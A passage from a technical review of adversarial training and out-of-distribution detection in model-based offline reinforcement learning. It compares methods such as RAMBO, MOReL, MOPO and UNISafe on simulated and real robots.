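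RAMBO set λ, the weight on its adversarial term, to either 0.0003 or zero, depending on the dataset. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* tested a wider range on a half-cheetah dataset. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave roughly the same value estimates, but at 0.05 and 0.1 training broke down and the estimates collapsed to huge negative numbers. The apparent lack of effect at small weights fits awkwardly with the 132 points that the adversarial term added in RAMBO's own test. However, the value estimates come from one dataset and the scores from twelve, so a tiny weight may still help on some of them.

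Herremans and colleagues avoid part of this trouble in their 2024 method, where the adversary is a second network g and the original model p stays as it is. The second network minimises

$$J_g=\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p)+\eta\,\ln g(s',r\mid\cdot)\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the distorted prediction and the original, and the second makes high-value outcomes less likely. Because the two networks train separately, pessimism cannot worsen the fit to the data. Engineers can also compare the two predictions to see what the adversary changed. The program computes the KL term on the states that the imagined rollouts visit, so the constraint isn't limited to recorded states as it is in RAMBO.

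*Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, a later version of the work by Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, gives the reason for choosing KL, which is that it becomes infinite if the adversary allows an outcome the original model considers impossible. Bell-curve predictions never quite reach zero, so shifting one of spread σ by a distance m gives a finite KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). A budget of 0.02 therefore allows a shift of 0.2σ. If the model predicts the Hopper's height with a spread of one centimetre, the adversary can move the prediction by two millimetres, and with a spread of 50 centimetres it can move it by ten centimetres.

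This limit is sensible where the network predicts the spread correctly, but those predictions are unreliable in unfamiliar states, where the limit is needed most. If the predicted spread shrinks to zero, the adversary can't change anything. The benchmark robots are deterministic, so the 2024 experiments added a little noise to the actions to keep the set well defined.

The later version also extends a known guarantee to show that the policy's real return is at least its return against the second network, minus a penalty for the errors involved. The part due to the adversary is 2γr_maxε/(1−γ)², where r_max is the largest reward per step and ε is the total variation distance between the two networks' predictions. At γ = 0.99, an ε of just over 0.005 makes this part larger than the maximum possible return, so the guarantee is vacuous for all but tiny distortions, and the experimental results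 support the method better than the bound does.

RAMBO and the second-network method both alternate between updating the policy and updating the adversary, holding the other fixed each time. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the policy update account for how the model will respond and how the penalty weight will change. The method adjusts that weight during training to keep the model within its KL limit. On the one dataset where the paper compares the options, alternating updates did worst, accounting for the model's response alone helped a little, and accounting for both helped a lot.

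They then tested several methods with random noise added to the robots' movements, at 5% of each change in state. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets. CQL is a cautious method that doesn't use a dynamics model, and MOBILE penalises disagreement between models.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-driven adaptation | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
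| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

RAMBO trained against an adversary but lost a fifth of its score, far more than CQL, which trained without one, so pessimism about unfamiliar states evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. Policy-driven adaptation also had the best average on three tasks that simulate fusion reactor control, although the simulator was itself a learned model. Chen and colleagues found that the best size for the uncertainty set depends on how large the disturbances will be, which a designer may not know.

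Chen and colleagues measure KL in the opposite direction from Herremans and colleagues, with the original model first. If an altered model gives a 1% chance to an event that the original rules out, the KL is only about 0.01 in this direction but infinite in the other. The two directions give the same value for two bell curves of equal spread, so the choice matters little in these experiments. It would matter for a model that can predict several distinct outcomes. Total variation, which RAMBO's condition uses, is similarly lenient, because moving 1% of the probability counts the same however far it moves. Chen and colleagues also average their limit over the recordings, so, as in RAMBO, nothing directly limits how much the model can change away from the recordings.

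### Picking the worst of several models

Many programs already train several networks on the same recordings, and an adversary can choose among them. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) trains a small adversary to pick which of three networks makes the prediction at each step. The adversary does not alter the predictions, so every imagined state comes directly from a network trained only to fit the data. The method has no perturbation radius to tune, and the adversary's influence fades as the networks learn and their predictions converge.

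In Foffano's tests, the method clearly beat a version that averages the networks' predictions on a pole-balancing task. On a pendulum task, it learned slightly faster at first and then reached the same level. A test on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the player must reach a goal without falling into holes, shows the weakness of the approach. After 900 samples, Foffano checked the three networks' predictions for one move. The move had a 20% chance of ending in a hole and a 60% chance of bringing the player closer to the goal, but the networks predicted a 98%, 97% and 91% chance of falling. The adversary picked the second network, the only one that predicted no chance of getting closer.

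All three networks had made the same mistake, so every choice available to the adversary was a false failure. The adversary has no useful options if the networks differ too little, and Foffano suggests future work on ways to make them differ. The adversary has the most influence where the networks differ a lot, usually far from the data, but the predictions there are also the least reliable.

A designer can make the adversary's choice less extreme. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) draws N candidate models and uses the k-th lowest value among them. Raising N makes the estimate more pessimistic, and raising k makes it less so. With k above 1, a single outlier model can't determine the estimate, although a mistake shared across models, like the one on Frozen Lake, would still affect it.

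### Small pushes to impossible states

A cap on the size of a change does not account for how the numbers in a state depend on each other. Simulated robot arms often store a joint angle as its cosine and sine, because the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees back to zero. An angle of zero is then the pair (1, 0). If, for example, the adversary may move this pair by up to 0.3, it can produce (0.7, 0). The squares of an angle's cosine and sine always add up to 1, but these add up to 0.49, so the pair matches no angle the joint could have.

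A push of the same size could have given (0.955, 0.297), an ordinary rotation of about 17 degrees. The possible pairs of cosine and sine form a circle, and nearly every point the adversary can reach lies off it. Pushing the angle itself would solve the problem here. Queeney and colleagues' percentage pushes also help. If the joint is turning from 0 to 0.1 radians, making the cosine's change 2% larger and the sine's 2% smaller, or the reverse, leaves the pair within about 0.03% of the circle.

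Other constraints are harder to remove by rewriting the state. If the adversary lowers the torso of a Hopper standing with a straight leg by 0.06 metres, the foot again ends up below the floor. Since one step lasts 0.008 seconds, the torso would also have to drop at 7.5 metres per second, while the velocity stored in the same state may be zero. Changing a velocity by 0.06 metres per second, by contrast, would be a minor disturbance. A single radius sets the same numerical limit for metres, radians and metres per second, although dividing each entry by its typical variation would reduce this particular problem.

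Retraining the model doesn't restore these constraints, because a network that predicts an angle's cosine and sine as separate numbers can also produce a pair that isn't on the unit circle. Choosing one network from an ensemble at least avoids the error that comes from averaging valid predictions. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both represent angles, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle.

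### How pushes add up

Pushes also accumulate over a rollout, since each one moves the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose the adversary pushes by 0.06 at every step, always in the same direction, and the dynamics multiply any existing difference by a factor L per step. After n steps, the rollout has moved from where it would have been by up to

$$0.06\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})$$

The table gives this limit for three illustrative values of L.

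| Effect of the dynamics on differences | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink them by 5% a step (L = 0.95) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Leave them unchanged (L = 1) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Stretch them by 5% a step (L = 1.05) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

If the dynamics shrink differences by 5% a step, the displacement never exceeds 1.2, however long the rollout. After 40 steps, it can reach 40 times the limit on one push if the dynamics leave differences unchanged, and about 120 times if they stretch them. A hopping robot that has started to fall is probably closer to the stretching case in the bottom row. These numbers are upper limits, since real pushes change direction and the policy corrects for some of them. The push limit and rollout length resemble the Hopper settings of Herremans and colleagues, who list a size of 0.06 and rollouts of 40 steps. However, their formulas square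 that size to get the radius. If the code does the same, the radius is 0.0036 and the middle row ends at 0.14.

Shrinking the radius until the total drift is harmless would also remove disturbances that the designer wants. A heavier torso changes the Hopper's movement slightly and in the same way at every step, so its path drifts far from that of an unloaded robot, even though every state along it is physically possible. Distance from the original rollout therefore can't distinguish a real change in conditions from an error, and the designer needs another way to judge the states themselves.

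### An adversary guided by a faulty value function

A faulty value function can mislead the adversary even when the dynamics model is perfect. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes overestimated values in unseen states and actions as a main challenge of offline learning.

An adversary that follows the slope of the value function V needs V to be even more accurate, because training fits the values directly but not the slopes. If the error in V changes by one point over a distance of 0.01, it adds a false slope of 100 points per unit of distance. This can outweigh the true slope even when the values are almost right, and the adversary then pushes in an arbitrary direction.

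Many methods also use a value function that assumes the disturbances will stop after the current push. Herremans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their planner, which has no value function trained against the adversary. They argue that such a function should often agree with the one they use, because a Hopper that is past recovery has a low value under either. This argument is reasonable for falls but less so for a state that is safe in calm conditions and dangerous under a second push.

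These faults, together with errors in the dynamics model, lead to two kinds of bad training.

A false failure occurs when the adversary reaches a state that is impossible, or one that is possible but wrongly valued as hopeless. Training then lowers the value of the real state and action that led there, so the policy avoids them. Small amounts of pessimism add up over the horizon, as errors in the dynamics model do.

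The collapse of RAMBO's value estimates is an extreme case. According to *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, the adversarial update drives the model towards regions where the value drops sharply. Those low values then pull down the next round of estimates, so the adversary can drive the model towards even lower values.

A policy can also adapt too closely to one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a robot that learns to lean against a force the adversary keeps applying. Once the adversary is gone, the robot still compensates for the missing force and may become unstable. The paper proposes training against several adversaries, so that the policy gains little by adapting to any one of them. The pushes can still be implausible, because all the adversaries can exploit the same error in a model.

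The adversary may instead push the rollout into states where the model's errors favour the policy. For example, it might tip the Hopper into a deep lean that never occurred in the recordings. The push looks successful because the value function gives the lean a low value. The real robot would fall, but the dynamics model, which has no data there, predicts that it springs upright and shoots forward. The policy receives the reward for this predicted motion, and training raises the value of whatever led to the lean.

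In this case the adversary has led the policy to an error it might never have found by exploring on its own. Foffano describes how such errors spread when a program plans forward, because the misleading value of a state that cannot exist can change the value of a real one. If the value function comes to overrate the lean, the adversary will also start pushing away from it, and a real weakness there will go untested.

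The training target for the model can make this worse. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* first proposes training the model so that the value of its prediction matches the lowest value among states near the recorded next state. Any state with the right value satisfies this, even one that looks nothing like the recorded state. The paper points out that later steps then start from unfamiliar states and the errors compound. To avoid this, it still trains the model to predict the recorded transitions and uses the value target only to weight each transition.

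Another approach changes what the adversary is rewarded for. *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* (2024) takes a method that looks for "difficult but solvable" training situations and applies it to learned world models. This should exclude a torso that sinks through the floor whatever the policy does, but it may not exclude the deep lean, which a policy can solve inside the model.

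## Detecting imagined states unlike the training data

Besides capping the adversary's pushes, designers can check the imagined states. A detector scores each imagined state or step, with higher scores meant for those less like the training data. The program treats anything above a chosen cutoff as out of distribution, and might then end the rollout or penalise the adversary.

### Disagreement between networks

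The most common detector compares the predictions of several networks trained on the same recordings. The simplest score is the largest distance between any two of them:

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\ \lVert \mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert$$

Here μ_i is the next state that network i predicts from state s and action a. Suppose three networks disagree only about the height of a Hopper's torso. If they predict 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 metres after an ordinary step, the score is 0.02. If they predict 0.70, 0.95 and 1.30 metres after a step from a deep lean, the score is 0.60. One badly trained network can raise this score everywhere, because only the two most distant predictions count.

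The distance also ignores how much spread each network predicts. A gap of one centimetre means a lot if both networks expect the height to vary by a millimetre, and very little if they expect it to vary by ten centimetres. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, take the spread into account with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

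$$u=H_2\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_{k} H_2(p_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

The bell curve p_k is network k's prediction, and the entropy H₂ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of all K predictions pooled, and the second is the average of their individual entropies. Subtracting the second from the first removes the randomness that all the networks predict and leaves a measure of how much their predictions differ. If every network gives the same wide prediction for whether a dropped bag will spill, the score is zero.

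A program can compute this score exactly for bell curves, without drawing samples. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ and means a distance m apart, it reduces to

$$u=\log 2-\log\!\big(1+e^{-m^2/4\sigma^2}\big)$$

A gap of one centimetre scores 0.12 if the spread is one centimetre, but only 0.001 if the spread is ten.

The score cannot exceed log K, which is about 1.6 for five networks. Once the predictions stop overlapping, a slightly unfamiliar step and an absurd one score the same, so an adversary penalised by this score gets no signal about which direction leads back to familiar states. In a latent state of 1,000 numbers, two networks that differ by only a tenth of σ in each number reach almost 90% of the maximum for two networks. The score can also be negative. If two networks predict the same mean but one predicts a spread 100 times wider, they score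 about −0.95, which ranks the step as more familiar than one where their predictions match exactly.

There are other measures of disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues mention the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the pooled one, and *Biased Dreams* (2026) uses a geometric version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Frauenknecht and colleagues also sum a measure of uncertainty over the whole rollout, which can catch small errors that accumulate even when every step looks acceptable.

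The main drawback is having to train K networks and run them at every step. Copying a large world model several times would take a lot of compute, so Seo and colleagues train small separate networks to predict its latent states, ten for a simulated car and five for a robot arm. Computing a new state and its score takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer, and the networks need 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. They acknowledge that the small networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

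### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. If it trains only on recorded states, it should rebuild similar states well and others badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as a score for how unlike the training data an imagined state is. This takes one extra network, run once per state, and doesn't require the action as input.

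Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added such a detector to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts how the features of a camera image will change. (The features come from a vision network trained beforehand on other images.) They used a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the code during training so that similar codes stand for similar states. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and repeatedly narrows its search around the cheapest. The cost of a sequence is

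$$L=L_{\text{goal}}+w\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(y_i,z_i)$$

L_goal is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, z_i is the i-th predicted state, y_i is the autoencoder's reconstruction of z_i, and MSE is the mean squared difference. A plan that passes through unfamiliar states scores worse, but the planner can still choose it.

In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to push a pile of particles, push a rope, or move a cloth until the scene matched a goal image. The training data came from random actions, and Jing and Boularias kept the datasets small so that the world model would be imperfect. They measured the result by Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each particle lies from the nearest one in the goal arrangement, so lower is better.

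| Task | Training data | No detector | Best weight for the task | Same weight for all (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 100 trajectories of 20 frames | 0.391 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Rope | 1,000 trajectories of 20 frames | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 |
| Cloth | 100 trajectories of 5 frames | 9.228 | 5.372 | 5.372 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best weight for each task. A single weight of 0.25 still improved all three, by 7%, 18% and 42%. But each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the effect of the weight is erratic. At 0.125, results on the particle task were worse than with no detector. The gain on particles could easily be chance, but the gain on cloth is harder to dismiss because every weight tested helped. Jing and Boularias don't report how often the arm reached its goal.

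### Familiar states after impossible steps

A deeper problem with reconstruction error is that it depends only on the predicted state. A world model tends to predict states like those in its training data, whatever its input. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car and a model whose training data never included the car entering a certain hazardous region. When the imagined car drives into that region, the model's next frames show it somewhere safe, an impossible jump between frames that each look ordinary.

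They measured the effect with density estimators, networks that estimate how probable an input is under the training data. They used each detector to train a filter that judges whether the car can still avoid failure. With a detector that scored only the latent state, the filter mistook 44% of unsafe states for safe ones. Scoring the state together with the action cut this to 12%, and the Jensen-Rényi score, which also depends on both, cut it to 5%. (Density has a further weakness in high dimensions, where even the most probable point can look unlike any recorded one.)

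Optimisation makes the problem worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a planner of the same kind as Jing and Boularias's. In one task, it had to find a way through a door between two rooms. The share of plans that worked in the simulator peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, although the model's predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues then tested whether various scores could distinguish the plans that had stopped working from those that still worked. They report the probability that a failed plan scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance level. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state scored 0.47 on this task and 0.46 on one where an arm moves a cube. The best of the other scores based on predicted states reached 0.56 and 0.63.

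Their own remedy checks the transition between consecutive predicted states. A small network infers which action would lead from one state to the next, and the planner penalizes a plan if this differs from the planned action. The world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network infers only the sum of the five. The network trains in minutes on one graphics processor, and the check added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tasks. Success on the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%.

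This check suits a planner better than an adversary. It assumes that the robot's action explains the whole change from one state to the next, but an adversary that simulates a gust of wind or a slippery floor is supposed to cause changes that the action doesn't fully explain. The check would probably penalise realistic disturbances along with impossible ones.

### Surprise at a real observation

A world model can also act as its own detector. It keeps a summary h of what has happened so far and makes two estimates of the current latent state z, one from h alone and one from h together with the camera image x. In a familiar environment, the image changes the estimate little. If the environment changes, the two estimates differ more, and the KL divergence between them measures how unexpected the image is given h.

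Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a cutoff by comparing the surprise with two other quantities from the same model. An observation counts as normal if

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)]$$

where h₀ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the image improves a guess made without any history. Suppose the full estimate is 20 units from a blind guess and 3 from a guess based on the image alone. The limit is then 17, so a surprise of 1 passes and a surprise of 25 doesn't.

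The tests used agents trained in video games and robot simulations, with the environment changed after training. In unchanged environments, the method raised false alarms at most 1% of the time. RIQN, an earlier ensemble method, raised them 17% to 43% of the time on four Atari games. When the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, the new method detected the change immediately. But it was no better than chance at detecting changes in the damping of a four-legged robot's joints, the sort of physical change that robust training usually targets.

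Computing surprise requires an image x, which a purely imagined state does not have. A program could turn the predicted state into an image and use that as x, but the image would contain only what the model had already predicted. Surprise is useful when a robot is operating, or when engineers replay an adversary's scenario on the real system.

In one of the experiments, an agent in a small grid world had learned to walk through a door from left to right, so it had almost never seen the door from the other side. When it later saw that side, the detector reported a novelty. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%. The other detectors share this limitation, since they too learn only from what the recording policy visited.

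### Setting the cutoff

Except for the surprise test, these detectors only produce a score, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which a state counts as out-of-distribution. There are usually no out-of-distribution examples to tune it on. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cutoff from normal data alone.

Suppose an engineer holds back 100 recorded trajectories from training and wants at most 5% of normal trajectories to raise a false alarm. The detector gives each of the 100 a single score, and the engineer sorts them from lowest to highest. The obvious cutoff is the 95th score, but this is slightly too low. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions around and between the sorted scores. It falls at or below the 95th with probability 95/101, or 94.1%, which misses the target. The 96th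 gives 96/101, or 95.05%. In general, for N trajectories and an error rate α, the cutoff is the score with rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The "+1" is the finite-sample correction, and it accounts for the new trajectory itself. Some systems skip it, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which treats its error rate as approximate for this reason. The correction also sets a minimum amount of data. With 18 trajectories and a 5% target, the formula asks for the 19th score, which doesn't exist.

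The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 100 trajectories the engineer might have held back. For any one set, the actual rate is typically within about two percentage points of 5%.

The method ranks whole trajectories because the steps within one depend on each other, and the argument about equally likely positions fails for dependent scores. A trajectory is commonly scored by its highest-scoring step, as in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). Seo and colleagues found that a single noisy score could then push the cutoff so high that too many unfamiliar steps passed. They instead use the score that 95% of a trajectory's steps stay below. This gives a weaker guarantee, that at least 95% of normal trajectories will have at least 95% of their steps under the cutoff. A normal trajectory of 100 steps may therefore still contain five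 flagged ones.

In one car test, the training data contained no failures. Raising the calibrated cutoff by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states mistaken for safe ones from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 instead increased the share of safe states rejected from 7% to 15%.

### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues combine the Jensen-Rényi score and the calibrated cutoff in a system called UNISafe, which watches over a robot and overrides dangerous actions. An earlier system of this kind, LatentSafe, uses a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. UNISafe adds the uncertainty u to the state and replaces the classifier with

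$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where ε is the cutoff and κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε, so the system treats an unfamiliar step as if it were a crash. Leaving out a discount factor, it then learns a safety value by looking ahead in the world model:

$$V_t=\min\{\tilde\ell_t,\ \max_a V_{t+1}\}$$

A negative V means that, whatever the robot does, it will fail or reach a state where the model can't be trusted. When V at the predicted next state is below a small margin, UNISafe replaces the proposed action with the safest one it has learned.

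On the simulated car, the researchers trained the world model on 1,000 expert trajectories around an obstacle and 50 random ones, some of which could hit it. LatentSafe misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for LatentSafe. Across all safe starting positions, the two methods did about equally well, at 97% and 98%. UNISafe's advantage disappeared too when the data included 500 random trajectories, since the classifier could then learn the failures directly.

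In the next, harder task, a simulated Franka arm (a common research robot) had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
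| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi score | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted spread | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with variance of predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The variance of the predicted means gave slightly fewer failures than the Jensen-Rényi score, but only by preventing the robot from finishing in more than a quarter of runs. Even with the Jensen-Rényi score, the filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. With a task policy trained by imitation instead, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

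In the real-world test, a Franka arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data held 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures, and 150 random movements without contact. The researchers took 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse and replayed them through each filter. The tower still collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though they had set LatentSafe to intervene more readily to make the comparison fair. The gap is too large to be chance, but the blocks always started in the same arrangement, and the researchers set the cutoff using only 30 held-out trajectories.

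### Why an adversary breaks the guarantee

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means a new trajectory is drawn the same way as the held-out ones, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* points out that worn hardware or a change of operator strains this assumption. An adversary violates the assumption by picking trajectories for the damage they do.

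Even a mild change in how actions are chosen can make an error cutoff much less reliable. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied a fixed world model's errors in predicting 192 recorded steps of a real Franka arm. A cutoff meant to cover 90% of errors, set using a sample weighted towards small movements, covered only 55% in a sample weighted towards large ones. Both samples came from the same 192 steps, and nobody was searching for errors.

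Mittal and Gupta brought coverage back to 91% by weighting each calibration step by how much more common it was in the new sample. This correction is unlikely to protect a detector against an adversary. It requires every new situation to have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and a Hopper with its foot below the floor has no chance of appearing there. The weights would also go out of date each time the adversary learned something.

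Even if exchangeability held, the guarantee would still limit only false alarms, not missed detections. A detector that scored trajectories at random would pass calibration but miss 95% of the impossible ones. A good detector misses far fewer, but an adversary needs only one. If the adversary can reach 1,000 impossible states and the detector catches 99% of them, ten remain, and it will choose the one with the lowest value.

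A detector can still help without a valid guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, trained a safety filter for a simulated car against an adversary inside a latent world model. The adversary could alter each predicted distribution within a KL limit and was penalized for states that a density estimator scored as unfamiliar. They used conformal prediction to set the KL limit and the cutoff for unfamiliarity. In one version the car's steering sometimes reversed, and in the other a disturbance pushed the car sideways or along its path. The true dynamics were known, so they could count how many safe states the filter wrongly classified as unsafe.

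| Limits on the adversary | Reversed steering | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit and detector | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| KL limit only | 38.1% | 75.9% |
| Doubled KL limit and detector | 12.6% | 73.3% |

Removing the detector made the filter far too pessimistic. In a harder task, where a simulated arm had to slide one block onto another, the arm never succeeded with the filter trained without the detector, while the filter trained with it raised success from 44% to 73%. This detector scores only the state, an approach that did badly in the earlier car test. It may work better here because the adversary changes the predicted state directly, so the changed state can itself look unlike the training data.

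In the last row of the table, the adversary had more freedom, but the detector and its cutoff were unchanged. With pushes, the filter became almost as pessimistic as it was with no detector, so the adversary was evidently finding implausible states that the detector accepted.

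## Applying the limit during a rollout

When a detector flags an imagined state, the program can end the rollout, treat the state as a failure, subtract a penalty from the reward, or give the state less weight. Each rule changes the predicted return, which the adversary is trying to lower, so some rules drive the adversary towards the states the designer wants it to avoid.

### Ending the rollout

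A program that ends a rollout early must assign a value to the steps it leaves out. It can use the value function's estimate at the last state or count them as zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that counting them as zero is equivalent to moving the rollout into an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every reward is zero.

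Zero is a bad result on the Hopper, which normally earns points at every step until it falls, but it is the best possible result on Reacher, where the reward is minus the distance from the arm's fingertip to a target, minus a penalty for large torques. Under this rule, a policy trained on Reacher would benefit from leaving the familiar region at once.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving the absorbing state, called HALT, a fixed negative reward, −κ, at every step. Rewards everywhere else stay the same.

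A rollout enters HALT when the predictions of four networks differ by more than a cutoff. In practice, the program ends the rollout there and assigns it a large negative reward. For the Hopper, this is 50 points below the lowest reward in the recordings. To set the cutoff, the program measures the networks' disagreement on every recorded state and action, then adds β standard deviations to the average. The researchers tuned β separately for each dataset.

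They also prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can't exceed its real return by much, provided the model is accurate wherever the detector accepts it. However, the model may undervalue good policies that enter the flagged region, and the sooner they enter it, the larger the possible undervaluation. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns run from −100 to 100. The model can then undervalue a policy by at most 73 points if it first enters the region after 100 steps, and by at most 1.3 points if it first enters after 500.

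In one experiment on the Hopper, Kidambi and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so reaching the cutoff only ended the rollout. They then varied the cutoff as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recordings.

| Cutoff | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × largest recorded disagreement | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × | 3,543 | 3,596 |
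| 5 × | 3,245 | 3,028 |
| No cutoff | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Ending the rollout needed no added penalty here, because the Hopper's rewards are positive. Tight cutoffs gave poor policies because frequent sudden endings make the return hard to optimise. Loose cutoffs let the policy exploit the model, and the predicted return then rose above the real one. Kidambi and colleagues recommend tightening the cutoff when the model substantially overestimates the return. This advice is less useful with an adversary, because the adversary's pushes lower the predicted return and can hide an overestimate.

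### Subtracting a penalty

*MOPO* replaces the cutoff with a charge on every step. It trains the policy on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the price. Unlike a hard cutoff, this lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, if the rewards are worth the charge.

The penalty is justified by a lower bound on the real return. Suppose u is at least as large as the model's true error, measured as a total variation distance, at every state and action. A wrong prediction can then misjudge the next state's value by at most c·u, where c depends on how large values can get. Discounting by one step gives γc·u, and the sum of these amounts along an imagined rollout bounds the total overestimate. If λ = γc, the penalty subtracts this whole sum, so the penalised return can't exceed the real one.

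For rewards of at most 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99, but the practical version used λ between 0.5 and 5. It also replaced u with the largest spread that any network predicts, which is not guaranteed to cover the true error. The researchers chose most of the settings by comparing final performance in the environment, so the experiments test a useful heuristic more than the bound.

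The penalty mattered most when the task required behaviour outside the recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new reward favoured jumping. The policy scored 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, while the best recorded run scored 1,809. In another, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The penalty raised the score from 19 to 2,531. On an ordinary cheetah dataset, the penalty made almost no difference (6,406 against 6,409).

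Kidambi and colleagues compare their method, MOReL, with MOPO on twelve D4RL datasets. MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and walker datasets, where a robot can fall, and MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets. MOReL's advantage on Hopper and walker may come from its hard cutoff, but the two methods also train their policies with different algorithms.

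*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind to each imagined transition when training policies for real robots.

### Who bears the penalty

In MOReL and MOPO, the policy is the only optimiser, so a penalty on uncertain states keeps the policy away from them. For an adversary that minimises the same reward, the penalty becomes a bonus for reaching uncertain states.

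In this invented example, an adversary can push a Hopper into one of three states. The first is a familiar stumble that would really happen. The other two are unfamiliar, and the model predicts that one is harmless and the other disastrous. The numbers give the remaining return as the adversary counts it, and the adversary picks the lowest in each row. The value function's estimate just before the push is 2,450.

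| Rule for unfamiliar states | Familiar stumble | Unfamiliar, predicted harmless | Unfamiliar, predicted disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,000 | 2,400 | 500 |
| End the rollout, use the last estimate | 2,000 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| End the rollout, count the rest as zero | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the policy 600 | 2,000 | 1,800 | −100 |
| Charge the adversary 600 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,100 |

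Counting the remaining reward as zero makes both unfamiliar states more attractive to the adversary than the real weakness. Penalizing the policy has the same effect, even for the state the model predicts to be harmless. Penalizing the adversary makes the unfamiliar states less attractive, but a penalty of 600 is too small to offset the predicted disaster; it would have to exceed 1,500. Ending the rollout at the last estimate removes the adversary's gain, however bad the model's prediction is.

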